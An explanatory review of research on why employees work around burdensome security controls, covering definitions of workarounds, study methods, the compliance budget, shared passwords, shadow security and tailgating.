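# Workplace workarounds and shadow IT as responses to burdensome security policy

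## What counts as a workaround and how researchers observe it

In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues report that some hospital emergency rooms keep their supplies behind a locked door with the code written on it. They explain that the code is there so that a clinician who forgets it can still get emergency supplies, but it also lets anyone else open the door.

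A workaround, also called a circumvention, is a knowing departure from a security control to get the primary task done. A security control is a rule or mechanism meant to protect systems, data or premises, such as a login, a timeout or a locked door. The primary task is the work a person is hired to do and judged on, as opposed to the security steps around it. In an emergency room, for example, the primary task is treating patients, and writing a door's code on the door is a workaround.

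People in hospitals, offices and engineering teams work around security policy by sharing passwords, propping doors open and using unapproved software. Many of them, like the clinicians Koppel and colleagues studied, accept that their organisation needs security. Workarounds are hard to study because managers usually don't notice them, or learn of them only after a breach exposes them.

### Workarounds, errors and sabotage

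Researchers have not settled on one definition of a workaround. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviewed 84 papers from information systems, the academic field that studies how organisations use computers. Thirty-two of the papers defined the term, and their definitions fell into five groups, one of which was broad enough to include honest mistakes. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk then built their own definition from the behaviour that the papers described. They define a workaround as another path to a goal when something blocks the path the organisation designed, with the block left in place. In the supply room, for example, clinicians are supposed to remember the code. A clinician who has forgotten it reads it off the door and reaches the same shelf without removing the lock.

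Whether an act counts as a workaround depends mostly on whether it serves the same goal as the approved procedure. After a hospital admitted an Arizona congresswoman who had been shot, several employees lost their jobs for looking up her medical records without a medical reason. An earlier study classed this as an "illegitimate" workaround. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk disagree, because the hospital had no approved way to read a patient's file without a medical reason, so there was nothing to work around. They also exclude the case of a worker who brought in viruses from a child's computer to infect a machine at work, which was sabotage because the worker's aim was to do damage.

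Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, defines workarounds much more broadly, as any goal-driven change to a way of working that gets past an obstacle, even if the goal is purely personal. This definition includes some fraud but, like the narrower one, excludes accidents, mistakes, inattention and attacks by outsiders. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about security policy, because fixing a badly designed control does not address fraud.

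Error and ignorance are harder than sabotage to distinguish from a workaround, because the visible act can be the same. Suppose a nurse walks away from a ward computer without logging out. The nurse may have forgotten, which is an error, or may never have heard of the rule. It is a workaround only if the nurse knew the rule and left the session open so that a colleague could carry on. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a study of a multinational company, similarly separates employees who are unaware of a risk or policy from those who find compliance too burdensome or impossible.

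If the definition requires knowledge, the same act can be a workaround for one person and not for another. According to Koppel and colleagues, hospital staff often learn workarounds as correct practice. A newcomer who learns to read the code off the door may not know that anyone objects. Strictly, the colleague who taught the habit is working around the lock, but the newcomer is not.

Several other terms overlap with "workaround", including "non-malicious violation", which means a deliberate breach of policy without intent to harm the organisation. *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) applies the term to employees who knowingly use their employer's systems in insecure ways. It is wider than "workaround" because it also covers breaches that serve no work purpose, such as switching off a web filter to watch football.

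Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that people use for work without the IT department's approval. Alter retells the case of a hotel chain whose limits on internet use made it hard for marketing staff to reach customers. One manager paid personally for a private network connection and used it from home, with the boss's tacit support. The connection was still shadow IT because the IT department had not approved it.

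Kirlappos and colleagues introduced the term "shadow security" for protective practices that staff devise themselves in place of official controls they find unworkable. For example, an employee who has no encrypted memory stick might carry a file on an ordinary one and delete the file afterwards. Using the ordinary stick breaks the policy, but deleting the file is an attempt to protect it. The attempt may well fail, since software can often recover a deleted file.

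### "Users Are Not the Enemy"

Until the late 1990s, research on passwords dealt mainly with technical mechanisms. Researchers knew that people chose short passwords and kept them until somebody broke them, and they usually concluded that users are careless by nature. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) agreed that people behaved this way but disputed that conclusion.

The researchers began with a web questionnaire about how people chose, remembered and used passwords. It drew 139 responses, about half from one technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then held 30 in-depth interviews at the technology company and at a construction firm. They analysed the answers using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from what people tell them rather than starting from a fixed hypothesis.

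The researchers explained workarounds as part of a loop. A company makes its staff change passwords every month. The staff cannot remember the new ones, so they write them down or number a familiar word (name1, name2, name3). The numbered versions are easy to confuse, so staff end up writing those down too. Once they have got round one rule, they respect the others less. The security department sees the results, decides that users are "inherently insecure" and brings in stricter mechanisms, which demand even more effort. Meanwhile, it follows the military "need to know" principle and tells users very little about real threats, so they have to guess. One manager who had never seen any hacking doubted that it was a problem.

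Memory was only part of the problem. The technology company issued individual passwords to people who worked in groups and wanted a shared one. The construction firm issued group passwords, which its staff rejected for personal information such as email. But the construction staff, who could plainly see the threats, took great care of their own passwords, which is hard to explain if carelessness is a fixed trait.

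The paper has weaknesses as evidence. Its claims about causes rest largely on employees' own accounts, and people who break a rule have some reason to blame the rule. Much of the behaviour it describes is ignorance rather than a workaround, such as the employee who thought a wife's maiden name made a safe password. One interviewee used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that they would be blamed if something went wrong, which has little to do with getting work done. But the loop is specific enough to check, and it gave later researchers a reason to examine the control as well as the person who breaks it.

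### Two research traditions

Many of the researchers who took up that idea work in usable security, a branch of computer science that studies how people deal with security mechanisms. They interview employees and watch them work, and they consider whether the control itself is faulty. According to the abstract of a talk by Sasse at the NDSS Symposium, a security conference, people commonly misunderstand the field as a way to make users obey whatever rules experts think necessary.

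Information-systems researchers, often based in business schools, borrow theories from psychology and criminology, turn the parts of each theory into questionnaire items, and test statistically which answers correlate with an intention to follow or break a rule. Guo and colleagues proposed a model of the motives behind non-malicious violations and tested it with a survey of people at work. With a large survey, researchers can compare the influence of several motives, which they cannot do with thirty interviews. They usually take the policy itself as given.

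Interviews were the most common source of data in the information-systems papers that Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk reviewed (30 studies), followed by observation (22) and documents (9). Only one study tested a theory of workarounds with survey statistics. This is partly because Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk searched for the word "workaround", whereas survey researchers tend to write about "compliance" and "violations". The two bodies of research cover much the same conduct under different names, and their methods are prone to different errors.

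### Asking and watching

Interviews are the best way to learn why someone got round a control and what they tried first, but people choose what to tell. For their 118 interviews, Kirlappos and colleagues advertised in a company newsletter, scheduled the first 120 people who replied, and paid each participant the equivalent of $40. The company's head of security promised that nobody would identify participants or follow up. The interviewers asked about experience with a set of policies and did not encourage confessions. These steps probably put people at ease, but volunteers may care more about security than their colleagues do. If interviewers don't ask directly about a practice, the number who mention it is a minimum for the number who do it.

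Shadowing, in which a researcher follows someone through their work, reveals habits that people find too ordinary to mention. Koppel and colleagues argue that hospitals cannot be understood without it. They shadowed clinicians, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, spoke to 19 security experts and IT staff, and collected further reports from medical discussion lists and earlier literature. They catalogued dozens of workarounds but gave no rates, so the catalogue shows that some supply rooms have their entry codes written on the door, but not what proportion do. People may also behave better than usual when a researcher is watching.

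Surveys can supply numbers, but many ask what people intend to do. *Understanding information security compliance*, a survey of 200 German employees, concluded that the intention to comply was a bad predictor of actual compliance, but that comparison also came from a questionnaire. To find out how much people's answers differ from their behavior, researchers have to measure the behavior separately.

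*Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared what people say about installing software updates with what they do. The researchers showed 2,092 survey respondents 11 messages that had prompted people to update programs such as Flash Player and Firefox, and used a security company's records to find when the updates were installed on 517,932 home computers. Respondents who answered for themselves said they would update within a week, and those who advised a friend recommended updating immediately, but most of the real users took a few weeks. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers included only computers that eventually installed the update. The survey also exaggerated the link between past updating habits and update speed, which was medium-sized in the answers but small in the records.

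Updating a home computer is very different from sharing a login at work, and the two groups in that study were different people. Wash, Rader and Fennell (2017), in *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, avoided the second problem by collecting both survey answers and behavioural data from the same 122 people over six weeks. For most behaviours, the survey answers were unrelated to the behavioural data. The exceptions were mostly tasks that call for a specific, regular action. People rarely focus on security, so even honest respondents often have no accurate memory to report.

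However, Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016), in *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, found in three experiments that scores on a questionnaire about security intentions correlated with some measured behaviour. People who scored high on awareness, for example, were better at recognising phishing, the fake messages and sites that trick people into giving up passwords. This is compatible with the conflicting evidence, because if everyone overstates their good behaviour by about the same amount, a survey will get the level wrong but still rank people in roughly the right order. A survey's estimate of how many employees share passwords is therefore less reliable than its finding that one group shares them more than another, though that comparison is also unreliable if one group has more to hide.

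### Under-reporting

Some wrong answers come from poor memory and some from embarrassment or fear. Survey researchers call the second problem social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that makes a good impression. For example, Adams and Sasse report that 50 per cent of respondents to the 1999 password questionnaire wrote their passwords down, but a footnote adds that the other half left the question blank. The true share could lie anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent.

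Abels, Smith and Ortloff (2025) note in *I never reuse passwords!* that the bias persists to some extent even in anonymous online surveys, and they describe two techniques that hide each person's true answer from the researcher. In a simple version of the first, randomised response, each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If *p* is the true share of people who share passwords, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/2 + *p*/2, so 70 per cent "yes" implies that 40 per cent share passwords. In the second, the unmatched count, a randomly chosen half of the sample sees a list of harmless habits, and the other half sees the same list with password sharing added. Respondents report only how many items apply to them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, the difference of 0.4 implies that 40 per cent share passwords. An earlier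 comparison that Abels and colleagues cite found randomised response problematic in practice and the unmatched count more promising.

Abels and colleagues developed a set of 13 questions to identify respondents who present themselves too well. The questions cover security habits that are admirable but rare, or frowned on but common. Scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with the standard general test of the same tendency, so people's honesty about security is partly separate from their honesty in general. The scale was validated on people without a computing background, so it can't be used unchanged on engineers.

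### Diaries, logs and planted tests

In a daily diary study, the same people answer a few questions every working day. They only have to recall the past few hours, and researchers can compare a person's busy days with the same person's quiet ones, which a single survey doesn't allow. This makes diaries well suited to studying when people break rules. However, diaries still rely on self-reports. People may skip entries on the days when they are most rushed, and daily questions about security may lead them to follow the rules more than they otherwise would.

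System logs do not depend on memory or candour, and they can cover a whole workforce. But they record what the system registers, which may not be what happened. When two people share a login, the log attributes both people's work to one employee. An electronic lock on the supply room would record a correct code every time, and an auditor would see perfect compliance. For this reason, Koppel and colleagues argue that rules and access logs are not enough to understand circumvention. Logs also reveal little about motive, since the record of an open session is the same whether a nurse forgot to log out or left it open as a favour to a colleague.

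In a planted test, the researcher or employer stages an event and watches the reaction, most often by sending staff a fake phishing email and counting who clicks. Everyone faces the same event, and the results don't depend on self-reports. But a person who clicks has usually been fooled rather than chosen to work around a control. A test of workarounds has to present a control that people recognise and have a reason to avoid, such as a slow approved way to send an urgent file alongside a quick forbidden one.

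Some researchers combine methods so that they can check one against another. Kirlappos (2016), in a thesis also called *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, drew on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations, and used survey data to test the account of shadow security developed from the interviews. If the two agree, it is less likely that a few talkative volunteers produced the pattern. Agreement does less to rule out under-reporting, because employees who hide a practice from an interviewer may also hide it in a questionnaire.

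## How the cost of complying leads people to stop complying

Adams and Sasse showed in 1999 that password rules could demand more than staff were able to give. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed a general account of how such demands lead people to break rules. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations and asked why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The main factors were the actual or expected drawbacks and benefits of complying for the employees themselves, and the drawbacks and benefits they thought it had for the organisation.

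Compliance cost is the time, effort, memory and disruption involved in obeying a security control. The compliance budget is the total compliance cost a person will accept before ceasing to comply. An employee might put up with a long password, an encrypted memory stick and a web filter, then refuse the next request even though it is no harder than the others. Beautement and colleagues describe compliance as falling once a person passes this threshold. Managers should therefore treat employees' effort as limited and use it where compliance matters most.

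Seventeen interviews can suggest a theory but are too few to test it, so they cannot establish how large a typical compliance budget is or whether it differs between a bank and a factory.

### What people count as a cost

Time is the easiest burden to see. Sasse's later slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, give examples such as spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords, or creating four passwords a year for systems used only once or twice. Sasse also counts mental effort and the disruption a security step can cause, including having to restart work. Someone whose session expires halfway through a form may have to log in and fill it in again.

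Complying can also harm people socially. Kirlappos's thesis borrows a classification from earlier research by Weirich. It includes the trust a person loses by refusing to break a rule for a colleague, and the risk of looking paranoid or unhelpful. Refusing to lend a password takes no time, but it can damage a working relationship. The classification also covers services that people lose because security blocks them, such as the ability to work from home.

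According to Sasse, the burden people perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and it builds up from one security task to the next. The frequency of tasks therefore matters as well as their difficulty. The journalist Wendy Grossman (2009), in the column *Human factors*, gives the example of logging on to six machines with six different passwords. Logging on in the morning and again after lunch is annoying but probably tolerable. If the machines log people out whenever they stop typing for two minutes, entering the same passwords becomes infuriating by the end of the day.

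Some employees respond to these burdens without breaking a rule, by avoiding the tasks that impose them. Sasse lists longer-term effects on business, such as staff who stop answering email from home, do without a company laptop or avoid working with other organisations. The employer loses some useful work in each case, but an auditor would find no violation.

### The decision as an inequality

In a simplified form, a person complies with a request when

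*B* + *pF* ≥ *c* + *E*

Here *B* is the benefit the person sees in complying, *p* is the chance of getting caught for not complying, and *F* is the penalty, so *pF* is the expected penalty. On the other side, *c* is the cost of this particular request and *E* is the effort the person has already spent on security. All of these are the person's own estimates, and all except *p* are in a common unit such as minutes of work.

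Suppose an employee thinks each login is worth ten minutes of trouble, counting both the benefit and the expected sanction, and each login takes one minute. At the tenth login, *c* (the time this login takes) is 1 and *E* (the time already spent on logins) is 9. The total is ten minutes, so the employee complies. At the eleventh, the total is 11 and the employee looks for a workaround, even though the login itself hasn't changed. Without *E*, the employee would compare ten minutes with one minute every time and keep logging in all day.

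Kirlappos's thesis lists five factors that influence the decision, adapted from Beautement and colleagues, and each fits one of these terms. Better design lowers *c*. A workplace culture that values security raises *B*, as does awareness of real threats. Monitoring raises *p*, and sanctions raise *F* if employees see the employer enforce them. Deadlines raise *c*, because they leave employees less time to spare for security. The thesis gives the example of employees who use a personal machine because they urgently need information that the company's web filter blocks.

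People don't calculate this inequality, and there is no reason to think that past effort counts minute for minute against the next request. The inequality also doesn't show when *E* returns to zero, which might be overnight, after a holiday or never. It treats compliance as a yes-or-no decision, an assumption that Kirlappos and colleagues criticised in earlier research. Shadow security doesn't fit either answer, because staff who practise it refuse the official control but still put some effort into protection.

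Employees usually know the consequences of a delay but can only guess at the chance of a breach. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, presented staff at an energy company with this kind of conflict in a survey that drew 1,256 responses. In one scenario, a group had to share a large volume of files before a deadline, but incorrect permissions locked some members out, and setting up access took about a week. The most common choice, at 32.6 per cent, was to email the restricted files to everyone on the group's mailing list. Respondents rated this the second riskiest option, with a severity of four out of five. Most of those who commented on the scenario described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the security risk as only potential.

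All four options in the survey broke the policy, so the 32.6 per cent figure does not estimate how many staff would break it. Respondents did not favour the options they thought safest, which suggests that security was not their main concern when choosing between violations.

### Ninety logins in a day

A physician told Koppel and colleagues that the clinic's dictation system timed out after five minutes and that logging in again took one minute. The physician estimated that logging in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

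At a minute each, an hour and a half of logging in comes to 90 logins. Over a 14-hour day, or 840 minutes, the physician would have had to log in about once every nine minutes. That is possible if we assume the system logs users out after five minutes without activity. Each new login would then take up at least six minutes, five of them idle and one spent logging in, so at most 840 ÷ 6 = 140 logins could fit into the day.

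Ninety logins would make for a very full day, though. At six minutes per cycle, they take up nine hours, which leaves five hours for all the dictation and any longer breaks, or just over three minutes per login. A doctor who saw patients in quick succession and dictated a short note after each one could come close to this. But the figure is one physician's estimate, given with a complaint, and nobody timed it. If the true number of logins was half as high, the physician still lost 45 minutes a day.

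The calculation also helps explain why the person who sets a timeout and the person who works under it can disagree so strongly. A single login takes a minute, which seems reasonable for keeping strangers out of patients' records, but ninety of them take up more than a tenth of the working day. The length of the timeout may matter more than the speed of the login. If the physician's logins were evenly spaced, no idle gap could last longer than about eight minutes, so a ten-minute timeout would remove nearly all the logins. Halving the login time would save only 45 minutes. However, the longer timeout would give a passer-by ten minutes rather than five to use an abandoned session.

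Koppel and colleagues do not report whether this physician ever bypassed the timeout, though clinicians elsewhere did. The case therefore illustrates how a small burden adds up, but it is not evidence that the physician became unwilling to comply.

### Why people break the same rule for different reasons

Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed 126 employees at the energy company and found that the burden of complying was only one of the reasons people gave for not following security policy. Others did not understand what a control protected against, and some could not comply however hard they tried. The three reasons are easiest to compare using one example, copying sensitive files to an unencrypted memory stick.

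Many employees broke the rules because complying took too much time and effort. Fifty-three per cent reported using personal unencrypted sticks to share data they thought sensitive, because these were faster and easier to use than the encrypted ones the company issued. They knew the rule but thought the encrypted stick was "not worth it for simple file transfers around the office", so more training would teach them little. Kirlappos and colleagues propose making the secure option the easiest one to use.

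Unawareness instead makes *B* too small. Employees rarely considered that a personal USB stick might bring malicious software into the company, and they believed that deleting the files afterwards was enough protection. Whether or not they knew the policy, the remedy is to explain the particular risk to the people taking it. A faster encrypted stick might solve the immediate problem, but the misunderstanding would reappear elsewhere. For example, employees also believed that the Windows password would protect the files on a company laptop lost on a train.

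Finally, some employees used unencrypted USB sticks because the company's encrypted ones were too small for their files. Others copied documents to their laptops because the network drive was full. The inequality does not apply to these cases because effort and goodwill could not have made room on either device. Only more storage can solve the problem. Explaining the risk would not help, since most of these employees already understood it, and a heavier penalty would force them to either stop work or hide what they did. They believed that the organisation would rather they broke policy than stopped working, and survey responses from managers supported this belief.

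It is not always clear whether a rule is burdensome or impossible to follow. Kirlappos and colleagues class remembering the large number of passwords that the company required as impossible, but an employee with an excellent memory might have managed it with great effort. A useful test is whether a willing employee with plenty of time could have followed the rule. If so, the problem is the burden, and the employer can reduce it by degrees. If not, the employer has to supply what is missing or drop the rule.

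An employer that misjudges why employees stop complying can make the problem worse. Generic security training, for example, adds to the cost of complying. Kirlappos argues in a thesis that it quickly uses up the limited effort employees have for security on information that has little to do with their jobs. Kirlappos and colleagues therefore recommend that employers fix unworkable controls before trying to persuade employees that the controls are worthwhile.

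### Is there really a budget?

The compliance budget could be a real quantity that security tasks use up and rest restores, or it could be a metaphor for an ordinary choice to skip any task that takes more time or effort than it seems to be worth. The ordinary choice is enough to explain why an employee avoids a slow memory stick. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) summarises Cormac Herley's 2009 argument that users' rejection of security advice is rational from an economic perspective.

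The two readings make different predictions about how dropping one security demand affects compliance with an unrelated one. Suppose an employer abolishes a pointless monthly password change. If people have a single budget for security effort, they should become more willing to use encrypted memory sticks, because they have more effort to spare. If they judge each control separately, only their handling of passwords should change.

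An experiment could test this by randomly assigning employees to one of three mornings: extra security steps, ordinary paperwork that was just as long and tiresome, or light work. In the afternoon, everyone would have to send the same file by either a slow approved method or a quick forbidden one. If the morning's work doesn't affect that choice, all three groups should use the forbidden method equally often. If people have a separate budget for security effort, the group with extra security steps should use it most often. If general tiredness is the cause, the security and paperwork groups should use it equally often, and both more often than the group with the light morning.

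A decline in compliance over the day doesn't by itself show that people are using up a budget for complying. Their time may be worth more as a deadline approaches, which makes the next request a greater burden regardless of what they have done before. They may also learn from experience that they can break a rule many times without anything bad happening, reasoning that Kirlappos and colleagues detected in employees' statements. That belief lowers the perceived benefit of complying and could steadily reduce compliance even if there is no budget to use up.

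Laboratory work on tiredness and passwords gives some support to the idea of depletion. In *Effect of Cognitive Effort on Password Choice*, Groß, Coopamootoo and Al-Jabri asked 100 people to create a password after mentally exhausting half of them. The exhausted group chose weaker passwords. However, people who reported mild exertion chose stronger passwords than those who were not depleted, which would not be expected if effort simply drained a budget. The experiment also measured password strength, and choosing a weak password is different from deciding to break a rule.

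Some of the best field data come from hospital hygiene, where staff also have to repeat a small protective step many times a day. *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (Dai, Milkman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) found that staff cleaned their hands on about 43 per cent of the occasions that required it in the first hour of a shift, and on 35 per cent in the last hour of a 12-hour shift. The fall was larger in more intense shifts. A limited compliance budget would produce this pattern, but so would fatigue from the rest of their nursing work.

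*The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, which analysed 42,349 occasions for hand cleaning, found something closer to a threshold. Compliance stayed stable as the workload rose to about 30 occasions an hour, then declined. This threshold was in the hourly rate, whereas a budget concerns the accumulated total. Thirty occasions an hour is one every two minutes, at which point staff may not have time to clean their hands and do their work. That added difficulty would explain the decline regardless of how much effort staff had already made. Hand cleaning also differs from obeying a login rule because its benefit to patients is more obvious.

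Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker, in *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap*, examine how the effort a security behaviour requires affects whether people act on their good intentions. That effort bears on *c*, the cost of a single request, which would matter whether or not people have a compliance budget. *A Logic for the Compliance Budget* (2016) begins to formalise the budget idea in logic, but its analysis is qualitative, so it does not estimate how much effort anyone will accept.

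Sasse described laboratory studies, then under way, that used a modified version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. Such ratings could measure the perceived burden of each control. To measure a budget, researchers would also have to add up the ratings over a day or a week and check whether the total predicted the next violation better than the burden of the next request alone.

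More recent writers still use the compliance budget mainly to interpret other findings. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), a study of computing students' attitudes to security, discusses it alongside "security fatigue", the weariness and complacency that come from constant warnings and password demands. The two ideas describe different employees. A fatigued employee may click through a warning without reading it, while one who has reached the limit of a compliance budget reads and understands the warning but decides that they have already spent enough of the day on security.

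## Shared logins, written passwords and open doors in offices

Kirlappos and colleagues developed the idea of shadow security from interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company who had volunteered to take part. They worked in Britain or the United States, in jobs such as customer service, network maintenance, finance and marketing. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. The three authors analysed ten interviews together to agree on categories, and one of them then applied these to all the interviews. The authors had already used the same interviews to distinguish burdensome rules from impossible ones, so the two analyses are not independent evidence.

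All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many of them nevertheless described trouble with the company's controls:

| What employees described | Number (of 118) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocked a work task | 53 | 45% |
| Security slowed their work | 47 | 40% |
| They turned to practices outside policy when security blocked a task | 43 | 36% |
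| They devised their own solutions because IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 | 32% |
| They wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 | 31% |
| They could not get information in time when circumstances changed, such as during an absence | 28 | 24% |
| They described staff using colleagues' accounts because access took too long | 13 | 11% |
| They kept working files on their laptops because of connection problems | 12 | 10% |

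The same person can appear in several rows, so the numbers should not be added up. They also depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. Kirlappos's thesis includes an analysis of 30 interviews at the same company, in which 15 people described sharing passwords to reach systems where they had no account. Some quotations appear in both analyses, so the two sets of interviews overlap. The figure of 13 out of 118 therefore probably underestimates how many employees shared logins.

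### Borrowed logins and written passwords

Credential sharing means using another person's login or letting someone else use yours. At this company it was often a way of coping with slow administration. One employee described a newcomer who received access to the team's systems about four months after joining, shortly before leaving, and used other people's logins until then. The newcomer could not have both obeyed the rule and done the job. The colleagues who lent their logins could have refused, but that would have left a teammate idle for months.

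A similar problem arises when the person with access is away. One interviewee who was away for a month let a colleague search their email for messages the team needed. Another, quoted in Kirlappos's thesis, said the company would have lost a £6 million contract if staff had not accessed information held by someone on long-term sick leave.

The thesis also reports a survey question about an employee who is going away and cannot properly delegate the power to grant access. Of the 865 people who answered, 53 per cent would leave their password with a trusted member of the department, 18 per cent would leave it with a temporary secretary, and 22 per cent would hand out logins meant for temporary workers. Only 7 per cent would open the system to the whole department, the one option that didn't involve passing on a login. None of the options was approved, so the answers show only which departure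 from policy people would prefer. The most popular option makes some sense for security, since it exposes the system to one known person rather than to everybody.

The company's written policy was confusing. It banned sharing passwords, but another clause implied that employees could use a colleague's password if "explicitly authorised to do so". None of the 15 employees who described sharing said they had such authorisation. Seven of the 30 refused to share at all, some because they feared being blamed for what somebody else did. One of them thought the risk to the company was small but the personal risk was significant.

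At a second company in the thesis, 43 of the 82 employees interviewed said that quick access set-up reduced the need to share passwords, and 29 said the same of easy password resets. This supports the view that slow access causes sharing, but the companies may have differed in other ways, and the evidence is again self-reported.

Employees wrote passwords down mostly because they had too many of them. One employee at the first company kept the list locked in a desk, probably next to the laptop, and admitted that this was "not too clever". Another had a five-page Word document of passwords. When someone borrowed a colleague's encrypted memory stick, the password usually came with it on a sticky note.

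Regular password changes added to the burden. Half of the 30 employees used a simple formula to create each new password, and nine of them changed only one digit. When a system rejected the name of the current month, one employee used "Summer01" for June and "Summer02" for July.

The second company gave its staff a password manager, a program that stores passwords. Thirty-eight of the 82 said it reduced their need to write passwords down, but 52 said it didn't work with every system they used. They wrote down the remaining passwords and protected the list themselves, for example by encrypting it or carrying the notebook with them.

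### How one person's fix becomes a team's habit

The multinational's email system blocked some types of attachment that employees needed for work. One interviewee told Kirlappos and colleagues that "the first trick that was taught to me" was to have the sender change the file extension, the letters at the end of a file name that identify its type. The filter then let the file through.

Kirlappos's thesis explains how such habits could develop. An employee in a hurry copies a file to an unencrypted USB stick. It works and nobody objects, so the employee does it again and colleagues start doing the same. New recruits then imitate the people who seem to know how things work. None of these studies followed a workaround from its first use to general adoption, so the sequence is reconstructed from what employees remembered.

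*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) analysed 608 responses to a survey that asked employees of a large company how they would handle security dilemmas. One respondent in the operations division wrote that it was "existing best practice for teams" to share logins to certain systems, because individual logins might not be working. A respondent in another division reasoned that colleagues on the same team with the same clearance were equally trustworthy. This reasoning overlooks that separate logins also serve to record who did what.

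Line managers matter because employees take their questions to them. Sixty-two of the 118 interviewees said the company did not communicate adequately about security, and 57 said they made sense of security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues. Twenty-nine said their managers decided who could access data. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. One could not recall any guideline about being responsible for the team's security awareness, and another passed on personal beliefs about what was appropriate.

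Three managers are too few to represent a multinational, but the second company had a similar problem. There, 65 of 82 employees described managers who did not accurately understand the policy and advised whatever they thought best.

Managers also have reasons to approve a workaround, because their teams have work to finish and a manager who insists on a slow procedure has to explain the delay. One employee in the thesis shared a password with a senior manager while keeping a log during an emergency. The employee said senior staff had discussed the practice and accepted it because the policy didn't fit the needs of the business. Such approval also makes punishment seem unlikely.

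Trust between colleagues makes it harder to refuse a workaround. Across the two companies, 94 per cent of interviewees described situations where security required them to act as if they distrusted a colleague, for instance by refusing to share a password or by locking their screen. In 85 per cent of those cases, they put the relationship first.

Teams can also pass on protective habits. Twenty of the 118 interviewees said that colleagues' actions encouraged them to behave securely. One had a teammate who turned the display upside down whenever somebody left a computer unlocked. In the survey that Becker and colleagues analysed, one respondent would use an unlocked machine to email the whole team as its owner, offering to buy everyone ice cream. The prank teaches people to lock their screens, but it also involves using someone else's login.

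When somebody reports a problem, the security department has a chance to correct a team's unsafe habit. Eight of the 118 said their reports seemed to go unnoticed. One had pointed out that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files, but felt that nobody listened to such warnings. Another 13 saw no attempt to improve security, and 19 worried about poor management of access rights. One of the 19 knew of five or six people who had left the business or changed jobs within it but still had a password.

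The figure of eight may understate the problem, because only people who had reported something could complain of being ignored, and the researchers don't say how many had. Other employees may have given up before reaching the security department. In the smaller set of 30 interviews, half described the IT helpdesk as slow, unreliable or useless, or preferred not to use it. An employee who gets no answer has a reason to fix the next problem privately. The security department then receives fewer complaints and may conclude that its controls are working.

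If security habits spread locally, they should differ between parts of a company, as Becker and colleagues found. Employees in sales and services mostly relied on existing rules and systems to solve security problems. In operations, more than half of those with the most developed attitude to security were "fatalists", who doubt that their own actions make much difference. But the divisions also did different work with different systems, which could explain the pattern even if colleagues never influenced each other.

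### Where home-made protection works and where it fails

Shadow security is safer than ignoring security altogether, and some of it is quite careful. One employee in Kirlappos's thesis sometimes lent a login to a contractor who needed to finish a job quickly, and changed the password afterwards. Another set a temporary password before lending an engineer the account, and restored the original when the work was done. The second method is better because the engineer never learns the usual password. Both methods stop the borrower from logging in again later, but neither limits what the borrower can do in the meantime.

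The employee who copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them was also trying to limit the danger. Software can often recover deleted files, because deletion usually removes only the record of where they are stored and leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them. Deletion also doesn't help if the employee loses the stick on the way to a meeting, before deleting the files, and it doesn't protect against malicious software.

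Kirlappos and colleagues did not establish whether this employee knew that, so it is unclear whether an explanation would have changed anything.

People tend to protect against the risks they can picture, such as a stranger finding a memory stick or a contractor returning to use an old password. Their methods fail against risks they don't know about. *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015) reports more practices of this kind from interviews at a different organisation and notes that some are less secure than employees think.

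Security measures that employees devise themselves also take effort. One of the 118 interviewees carried two company laptops, one locked down for daily work and the other open enough to install technical software. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that an arrangement like this can quickly exhaust a person's compliance budget. The employee may eventually leave the locked laptop behind and do everything on the less restricted one.

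Whether shadow security helps an organisation depends on what employees would do otherwise. Kirlappos argues in the thesis that it protects better than plain non-compliance when people are unwilling to follow the official rule. The argument is convincing for the newcomer who waited four months for access, since the official rule offered no way to work, but less so for someone who has an encrypted memory stick in a drawer and uses an ordinary one to save a minute. If home-made methods were unavailable, that person might well use the encrypted stick.

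### Tailgating and propped doors

Tailgating means following someone through a secured door without using one's own badge or code. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) describes a typical attack, in which an intruder posing as a delivery worker asks an employee to hold the door or slips in behind them. The attack works because employees routinely hold doors for each other. One interviewee in Kirlappos's thesis knew the company had told staff not to let anyone follow them in, but thought it impolite to slam a door in someone's face.

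Holding a door out of politeness is a non-malicious violation, but it isn't strictly a workaround unless it helps someone get their work done, such as a person who has forgotten a badge and needs to get to a desk. In either case, the burden of complying is mainly social. The employee has to treat someone who is probably a colleague as a possible intruder, and a faster badge reader would not make that less awkward.

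Companies know little about how often tailgating happens. In a survey by ASIS, an association for security professionals, 61 per cent of organisations named it as their most common access-control problem (SecurityWorldMarket, *Turning the tables on the tailgaters*, 2025). That figure reflects what organisations believe, and badge records can't check it because they include only people who used a badge. An employer could get a better estimate by counting the people who pass through a door and comparing the total with the badge records.

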